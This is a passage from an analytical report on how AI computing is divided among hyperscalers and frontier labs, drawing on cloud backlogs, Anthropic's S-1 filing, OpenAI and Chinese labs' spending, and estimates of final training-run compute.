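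Microsoft gives the most useful split. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that about 75% of the company's spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, up from 50% a year earlier. Total spending rose by 30%, so spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while everything else fell from $17 billion to $11 billion. Part of this shift may be due to lease timing, because Microsoft mostly uses finance leases for data-center sites and signed relatively few of them this quarter. Higher memory prices also raised the short-lived figure without adding computing power.

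Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how much of this spending goes to its chips. Its Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion in the quarter to 25 October, equal to 29% of what the four companies spent in the quarter that ended four weeks earlier. That revenue includes sales to other buyers, so the four probably spent less than 30% of their total on Nvidia's products. The rest went on other companies' chips, chips they designed themselves, memory, buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

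These totals are good evidence of how fast the hyperscalers are adding equipment, but they don't show who will use it. The best evidence for that is what executives have told investors.

### What the companies have said about dividing capacity

Google has given the only published percentage, saying that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to Google Cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That half includes running Google's own Gemini models for businesses, through an API and paid subscriptions, as well as renting chips to outside customers such as Anthropic. The other half covers DeepMind and systems such as the one that recommends videos.

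Frontier models are therefore on both sides of Google's line. An invented example shows how little the 50% pins down:

| Use of 100 Google chips | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: rented to frontier labs | 10 | 30 |
| Cloud: Gemini for business customers | 10 | 15 |
| Cloud: everything else | 30 | 5 |
| Internal: DeepMind | 15 | 40 |
| Internal: search, ads and recommendations | 35 | 10 |
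| All frontier-lab work | 35 | 85 |

Both cases are consistent with Google's statement. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind, including the Gemini work done in Cloud, uses slightly under half of Google's total, but this depends on a judgment about how much the internal systems need.

On Microsoft's call with investors in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company first meets the needs of its own products, such as the Copilot assistants in Office and GitHub, then those of its research teams, and gives Azure's customers what remains. She added that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. She thus acknowledged that Microsoft was holding back chips it could have rented out, but it is hard to estimate how many, because she gave only a lower limit for Azure's lost growth, and converting that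 growth to chips depends on prices that Microsoft doesn't publish. Even a chip count wouldn't separate use by Microsoft's models from use by OpenAI's, because Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has been less informative. He told investors in October that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the new capacity almost as fast. At that rate Amazon installs about 570,000 chips a quarter, or 2.25 million a year, though many of them are presumably Trainium chips, which are slower than Nvidia's best. He didn't say how many Amazon keeps for its own models and its shops.

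Jassy's "customers" include frontier labs as well as ordinary businesses. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements since July includes Columbia University's medical center, the drug maker Novo, OpenAI and Meta, with one entry each and no amounts.

Meta has no cloud business, so outside customers don't complicate its accounts, but it runs two kinds of AI. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, credited AI with extra advertising revenue through better recommendations and described the investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs as the source of new revenue later on. Neither remark came with a figure. Many of Meta's recommendation systems are now large transformers, the same type of network that underlies chatbots, so even a published figure for Meta's training would combine models that choose what appears in an Instagram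 feed with models meant to compete with Claude.

### What customers have promised to buy

Contracts with outside customers are easier to trace. Companies must report their remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue they haven't yet earned. Investors usually call this the backlog. A frontier lab that rents chips for years at a time adds a great deal to it.

Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* release. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion and that of AWS was $578 billion. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives the minimum it must pay each cloud company whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

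| Cloud company | Backlog, 30 September 2026 | Anthropic's minimum commitment | Commitment as share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $567.7 billion | $114.5 billion, through 2033 | 20% |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion | $110 billion, through 2036 | 19% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $44.9 billion | 7% |
| Total | $1,823 billion | $269.4 billion | 15% |

The last column is an estimate, because the dates may differ by some months and the two sides may not count the same contracts. For example, a backlog can exclude lease payments, which would make Google's 20% too high. But Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. If all of that were already in Alphabet's backlog, Anthropic's share would be 42% to 47%.

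OpenAI matters more at Microsoft. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $281 billion. Microsoft did not give OpenAI's share in its September release. If OpenAI still owed about the same amount, the two labs together would make up 48% of Microsoft's current backlog, but OpenAI has used up some of its contract since January and may have changed it. At Amazon, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract in November 2025. That contract and Anthropic's commitment together make up about a quarter of the AWS backlog, not counting OpenAI's further agreements. Oracle probably depends on OpenAI most of all. In September 2025 it reported a backlog of $455 billion, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from it.

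These shares can't be read as shares of the chips now running, because labs sign unusually long contracts and ordinary customers often pay as they go, which adds nothing to the backlog. Anthropic accounts for 19% of the AWS backlog, but its commitment, spread evenly, would be about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annual revenue rate of $184 billion. The same calculation for Google gives about $16 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's current revenue.

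Other features of the backlog suggest that the labs' share of AI chips is higher than their share of the backlog. Microsoft's backlog includes Office subscriptions, and AWS's includes storage and databases, so the labs must account for a larger share of the part that needs accelerators than of the whole. Some frontier work also appears under other customers' names. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the three clouds, which sell Claude to their own customers and bill them directly. If a bank commits to spend money with AWS and uses it on Claude, the backlog lists that commitment under the bank's name. Rijo also found $16.8 billion in Alphabet's backlog from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, and that contract alone doesn't show who will ultimately use the computing power.

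The backlog doesn't separate training from other uses. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, so the same contract covers its experiments and its answers to customers. The backlog also leaves out the computing that hyperscalers supply to their own labs. DeepMind, for example, doesn't sign a contract with Google for its TPUs. Meta reports no cloud backlog because it sells no cloud services, but the capacity it rents counts in the backlogs of Google, Amazon and others.

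How well this evidence supports the defence that most uses are benign depends on the company. Most of what Microsoft has contracted to supply may be for buyers other than frontier labs, but only by a small margin. The same claim about Amazon looks safer, at least on the contracts whose size is known. For Google it is a guess, because the largest frontier lab it supplies is its own.

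## How the frontier labs account for computing

Frontier labs that rent their chips are the customers in many of the contracts that make up the cloud companies' backlogs, and their own accounts have to show what they used the capacity for. Anthropic has now published its accounts in a Form S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. It filed the form on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before announcing on 18 November that it had priced the shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent filing is still confidential, and SpaceXAI's results are included in those of its owner, the rocket company SpaceX.

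### How a rental bill becomes an expense

Unlike a hyperscaler that owns its chips, a lab that buys computing time usually has no asset to depreciate, so it records the cost as an expense in the period when it gets the capacity. Anthropic told investors that it recognizes these costs "as compute becomes available to us", according to Tom's Hardware. The expense is therefore the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. That is about 5% of its computing costs over the same period.

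The lab then divides the bill among the lines of its income statement according to what the chips did:

| What the rented chips do | Expense line |
|---|---|
| Answer paying customers | Cost of revenue |
| Train models, run experiments, help the lab's own researchers | Research and development |
| Answer people who use the free version | Sales and marketing |

A frontier lab's accounts are more informative than a hyperscaler's because the lab books the training of its own models under research and development, wherever the chips are. In a hyperscaler's accounts, the line where computing costs appear depends mostly on whose model the chips are running.

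US accounting rules also require companies to expense research as they do it. If a lab spends $1 billion training a model in the spring and sells access to it in the autumn, it records the $1 billion as an expense in the spring and only the cost of answering customers in the autumn. This makes profits volatile, but it is useful here because a lab's reported research spending tracks current chip use more closely than depreciation does.

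### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

The first three rows of the table below are Anthropic's figures from the filing. The last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware, and the percentages are shares of all compute and infrastructure spending.

| January to June | 2025 | 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filing |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
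| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | Estimate |

The last row is the compute bill minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because cost of revenue can include things other than chips, such as payment processing, and the estimate for free access is an upper limit.

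Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier. The cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, so the serving share fell from 44% to 27%. Anthropic also told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. It could presumably have sold more, so the size of the research share was at least partly a choice.

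OnlyCFO calculated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, would fall to about 55.5% if half of all research and development spending were counted as cost of revenue. That implies research and development spending of about $9.7 billion for the half-year, at least 61% of which went to chips. The remainder was mostly not compute, and much of it probably went to salaries and stock awards for researchers.

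### How firm the split is

Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. The choice of method can make a large difference. Suppose a lab rents 100 chips and uses 40 to serve paying customers during the day and 14 at night, with researchers using the rest. If the lab divides the rent by hours of use, serving accounts for 27% of the rent. If it charges serving for every chip it must hold ready for the busiest hour, serving accounts for 40%. An auditor could probably accept either method if the lab applied it consistently. The half-year figures are also unaudited.

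Cloud resellers add a second uncertainty. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The difference is about $3 billion for the half-year, and much of it goes to companies such as Amazon and Google that sell Claude to their own customers. If part of their cut pays for chips they run themselves, the $2.38 billion leaves out some of the computing that serves Claude, and the true serving share is above 27%.

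The $5.93 billion is also not all training, because it includes inference from Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude heavily. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips the staff's use takes.

For someone worried about the creation of dangerous models, it still seems right to count that internal use as development, because Claude is writing code for a company whose main project is building the next Claude. Anthropic added a warning in its first amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

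A defender of the chip makers could argue that much of the research spending is really a cost of serving ordinary customers. The best evidence for this, from OnlyCFO, is that models released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic apparently has to keep training new models to keep its customers, whereas a software company can sell the same program for years. Counting half of the $5.93 billion as a cost of serving customers, an arbitrary proportion taken from OnlyCFO's exercise, would raise the serving share to about 60%.

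This does little to support the defence, because customers' payments also help fund the next model. Someone who thinks that model is dangerous will not be reassured that a bank wanted it for drafting reports.

Some serving is also harmful, and Anthropic has tried to estimate how much. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile for investors, reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. Violations of commercial terms can be as minor as reselling access without permission, so the dangerous share is probably much smaller. However, the estimate can include only violations that Anthropic knows about or can infer.

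### The third quarter and the price of short-term compute

Anthropic's first amendment, dated 2 November, added results for July to September. Sacra gives compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months, up from $4.381 billion in the same nine months of 2025. The table's compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the reported half-year total and Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute.

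| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than 75% in three months, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which was half of the quarter's compute bill, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

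Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that demand exceeded what Anthropic had booked, so the company bought extra capacity at short notice and paid much more for it than under its long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply as its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, comes online.

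Because short-term compute costs more, the growth in Anthropic's spending overstates the growth in its chip use. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, the $5.0 billion would have bought only as much as $2.5 billion spent long-term. Anthropic's computing capacity would then have grown by about a third since the second quarter, assuming it had bought no short-term compute before. The factor of two is a guess, as Anthropic says only that the cost is significantly higher.

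The short-term purchases also make it risky to assume that the first-half split still holds. Serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half, and at that rate it would have cost $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 25% of compute spending. But Anthropic bought the extra capacity because customers wanted more than it could supply. If all $5.0 billion went to serving them, the serving share was at least 51%. Both assumptions are extreme, since a company with one shared pool of chips can serve customers on its existing chips and move its experiments to the new ones. A share between the two would still leave development with about half of the total or more.

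### Commitments of about $895 billion

Anthropic also disclosed on 2 November that it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The largest contracts that the company described by name are these:

| Supplier | Hardware | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | Google TPUs | about $161.2 billion |
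| Google | Google TPUs | at least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $44.6 billion |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about $41.3 billion |
| Total | | about $644 billion |

The total mixes minimums with maximums, so it is only a rough guide. The Google figure is $6.8 billion higher than the one in the October filing, which the previous section used. About $250 billion of the $895.4 billion lies outside these seven contracts, and Nolan's account suggests that much of it is for Anthropic Direct. The $895.4 billion excludes the later TPU purchases of $125 billion to $150 billion mentioned in the previous section, and more than $20 billion for AMD's Instinct chips, because those deals have no fixed dollar amounts.

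About 44% of the money in the table is for TPUs and 39% for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia is therefore one of several sellers to Anthropic, and any argument about what sellers owe the public applies at least as strongly to Google and Broadcom.

The commitments are a weaker guide to chips than their size suggests. Sacra puts half of the money, $447.5 billion, before 2031 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Accelerators don't last nearly that long, so the later payments are probably mostly for buildings and power. Some of the capacity due sooner may also never arrive. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that some suppliers depend on outside funding to buy chips and could deliver late, or not at all, if they lost it.

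Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. That is nearly twice what it would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate, about $39 billion. The share sale was priced to bring in about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover those payments with little left over.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It has put off its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Everything known about its computing comes from press reports, testimony or outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI.

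OpenAI spent an estimated $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on development and $2 billion on inference, so development made up about 70%. In 2025 the split seems to have been roughly even. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the split stayed even, about $25 billion would go to development, five times the 2024 figure.

Anthropic's filing provides a test of such press-based numbers, because Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information, a technology news site. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training models, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The revenue and margin imply $2.7 billion for inference, which brings the total to $6.8 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the actual figure as $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, so the estimate was about 7% too low.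 Free access to Claude, which neither press figure clearly covers, could explain some of the gap.

That is a good result for the total, and it gives some reason to trust the OpenAI totals too. The split is harder to check. According to press figures, about 60% of Anthropic's 2025 compute went to training. This fits reasonably well between Tom's Hardware's estimates of 51% for the first half of 2025 and 66% for the first half of 2026, but it only compares one set of estimates with another. The estimates for OpenAI's 2026 budget also describe a plan, and these companies' plans change within months.

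The accounting treatment of free users matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, by Sacra's count, and most of them pay nothing. If OpenAI books the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing, as Anthropic does for Claude, the computing costs outside cost of revenue in its eventual prospectus will include a large amount of inference as well as development.

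The two labs seem to have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's development share fell from about 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from at least 51% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% in the first half of 2026. This may reflect their customers, since OpenAI has a huge consumer service and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay by use. The apparent divergence may also result partly from comparing figures in a company's filing with figures in press reports. Either way, half to two-thirds is a reasonable range for the development share of a leading lab's compute spending, though the share can change quickly, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

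Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which has tripled each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It has gone from a minor customer for chips to a major one in three years, so old estimates of what the labs use are almost no guide to current use.

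*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, offers weaker evidence on OpenAI. It describes an income statement, apparently OpenAI's, with $34 billion of costs. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, including about 81% of the cost of revenue. If the description is accurate, it confirms that OpenAI's chips appear mainly on another company's books. The payments to Microsoft don't show how much OpenAI spent on computing, because OpenAI has also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue.

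### SpaceX and the Colossus rental

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and now reports on an AI business that includes SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceXAI owns large data centers, so SpaceX has to record their chips as assets and depreciate them, as a hyperscaler does. SpaceX also rents chips to other labs.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX's AI business drove the company's first profit since going public, in the third quarter. According to Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's listing documents revealed a contract under which Anthropic would pay a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing. Part of the AI business's income is therefore rent from a competitor, so the profit doesn't show that Grok covers its costs, and the business's results are a poor measure of how much SpaceXAI trains or sells its own models.

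Anthropic's rental began with Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large AI data center. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic got more than 300 megawatts of capacity and roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, for both training and inference.

SpaceXAI had a technical reason to give up the chips in Colossus 1, according to Tom's Hardware, which drew on a report by the investment firm Mirae Asset. Colossus 1 contains three generations of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a step and must exchange results before any of them can start the next, so the fastest chips spend much of their time waiting for the slowest. Mixed hardware is a much smaller handicap for inference, because answering a customer takes only a small group of chips, which can all come from one generation. SpaceXAI moved its main training work to Colossus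 2, which it was building with only Blackwell chips, and Tom's Hardware expected Anthropic to use Colossus 1 for inference.

IDC and Tom's Hardware differ on whether Anthropic would train models there. A rental of this kind does not require the tenant to choose between training and other uses, and because Anthropic has a single pool of computing, the use probably changes from week to week.

The contract may also explain much of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter. At $1.25 billion a month, it would account for $3.75 billion, or 75%. Anthropic did not name the suppliers in the passages that reporters quoted, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, and the chips mainly served customers, the serving share of Anthropic's compute that quarter was well above the 27% of the first half.

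The rental has since grown. According to Anthropic's S-1, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the computing capacity, which is expected in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing from July to September.

This case suggests that sales records are a poor measure of frontier training. Nvidia sold the GPUs in Colossus 1 to a company that was training Grok. Within about two years, another company was using them, probably for a different purpose, but Nvidia's revenue could not reflect the change because no chips had been sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) partly addresses this problem by counting the capacity each lab uses, whoever owns it.

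One frontier lab or another was using those 220,000 GPUs throughout. The share of chips that frontier labs use is likely to be steadier than the share that trains models, and easier to estimate. The current lab's use of these GPUs may be temporary. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceXAI could then use the chips for Grok again.

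## How much computing the final training runs use

Anthropic's filing puts its final training runs in the same expense line as its experiments, and the other frontier labs rarely publish what a run cost. Outsiders therefore estimate the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. They convert that number into money when they want to compare a run with a lab's budget.

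### Reconstructing a run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the running time, by each chip's peak speed, and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilization in large runs is typically 30–50%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. OpenAI, for example, reported that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30% utilization:

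2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

The other method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

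Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only those parameters. It prefers this method when it knows the parameter and token counts, because it doesn't have to guess how fully the chips were used.

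For closed models, Epoch AI usually doesn't know the parameter count or the amount of training data, and often doesn't know the size of the cluster either. One alternative is to estimate training compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI takes models with known training compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and finds the point on the curve that matches the closed model's score. This can overestimate the compute used by a lab with unusually efficient methods, because the lab needs less compute to reach the same score.

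Other estimates rely on remarks by executives. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converted into a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI had even less evidence for Claude Opus 4 and relied mainly on the model being larger than Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose training compute was itself an estimate. It labels the result, 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, "speculative", which in its database allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction, compared with three times for "confident".

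### OpenAI's final runs in 2024

Epoch AI got its figure of roughly a tenth for OpenAI by dividing the estimated cost of the final runs by an estimated compute budget. The budget comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported. The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. They listed $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute, for a total of $5 billion. If it meant four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%.

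Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs by adding up the costs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025, allowing for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 was the largest of these models. Epoch AI had better evidence about its hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, than about its size. The last row of this table is the product of Epoch AI's ranges.

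| GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price of an H100 for an hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. The geometric midpoints of the ranges give a cost of about $390 million, so this one model probably made up most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI estimates for all the final runs. GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had at the time, was far cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $19 million to $93 million at 30% utilization and $2 an hour.

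The one-tenth estimate is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that final runs used a minority of OpenAI's development compute is much firmer. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion and the other models another $100 million, the final runs would have accounted for 26% of the $5 billion.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The evidence is better for the two Chinese companies. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings state what they spent on computing for research and development. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can often estimate how many operations it took to train them. The last row below is the share multiplied by the spending.

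| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Cost of final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |

To estimate cost, Denain and Wu divided each model's operations by the speed the chips would actually have reached, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price. They assumed that both companies used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links, and paid $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed 15–35% utilization for pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from its main body of data. For reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating outputs, they assumed lower utilization, but give 5–20% in the main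 text and 1–10% in the appendix. Lower utilization makes a run more expensive, so the choice between these ranges matters for any model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

They then ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Each time, they applied the same price and set of utilization rates to every model, because a wrong guess about the market would be wrong for all of them. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors cancel and made the result look more precise than it is.

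MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final training run Denain and Wu estimated cost $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share falls to about 12%. That understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the $141 million denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo. If Hailuo used about a third of research compute, matching its share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be about 18%.

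Z.ai's 12.3% is probably a little too high because its filing counts fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owned or leased for research.

### Where the rest of the money went

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. No public source breaks that sum down further, but the history of GPT-5 gives some idea of why it is so large.

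GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to methods that appeared around September 2024 for improving a model with reinforcement learning after pre-training. Before then, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for everything after it. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind of post-training matched one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind.

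The new methods made the final run cheaper, but OpenAI had to test them extensively. Tests take longer on larger models, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its models at coding. According to projections in The Information, OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-5's final run had cost $390 million, the estimate above for GPT-4.5, it would have been about 4% of the 2025 total.

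Synthetic data makes it harder to decide what counts as part of a final training run. If a lab uses a large model to write the training data for a small one, the small model's final run could reasonably include the computing used to train the large one. Epoch AI raises this problem but doesn't settle it.

### Why followers might need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier can learn from those ahead by reading their papers, hearing rumors, studying how their models behave, and training its own model on text their models generate, which is called distillation. Even learning that something is possible saves money, because the follower knows where to look. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to use a larger share of their development compute for final runs.

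MiniMax fits, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Slight evidence suggests that Z.ai also distilled, because its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. That seems right, because there are only three companies, their error bars are wide, and one company's share falls from 23% to 12% when a single family of models is excluded.

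Epoch AI has also argued that copying favors small labs less than people think, because large labs read the academic literature too and researchers move between large and small labs in both directions. Even if MiniMax and Z.ai learned from others, they still spent several times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs.

### A check in physical units

The shares so far compare final runs with a lab's own budget. Comparing a run with the world's chips is simpler if we count operations instead of money.

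The largest run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which SpaceXAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the end of 2025, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, a figure that the next section examines. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a year at 30% utilization they would perform:

16 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations

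Grok 4's run is about a third of one percent of that, and its share of chip time is even smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s for a little over 100 days, and cost $490 million. The run used more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai together used for all their development, but only 0.18% of the 140 billion hours that 16 million chips provide in a year.

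The two results differ because 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million hours implies a utilization of about 56%, which is higher than usual. One of the estimates may be off, since both rely largely on vague public statements by SpaceXAI. The stock of chips was also smaller while Grok 4 was training. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly tripled during 2025, so an average of around 10 million for the year is more realistic, which makes the run's share of operations about 0.5%. The share stays well below 1% under all of these corrections.

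Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If all 30 were as large as Grok 4, they would total 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what the chips of late 2025 could do in a year. The real share should be lower, because the 30 models are spread over two years of growing chip supply and many will be smaller than Grok 4. But the projection leaves out models that aren't public or prominent enough for Epoch AI to estimate.

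Some runs may also be much larger. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025, and no comparable estimate has appeared for the closed models of 2026. The lack of estimates doesn't mean that labs stopped building bigger models.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year over the long run. A run on that trend in mid-2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 1.7% of what the chips of late 2025 could do in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If both trends held, the largest run's share of the world's computing would roughly double each year, starting from a very low level. But run sizes don't always follow the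 trend, and GPT-5 is an exception.

### Whether the final run is the right thing to count

Critics of the chip makers can reasonably object that all of these small percentages leave out the computing used for the experiments behind each run, including the experiments that failed.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Anthropic, on the need for experiments before a long and costly run: "You want to be sure that you’ve algorithmically got the right thing". Grok 4 may have had too few such experiments. Its pre-training run was exceptionally large, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to Transformer, some people suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other labs had found through experiments.

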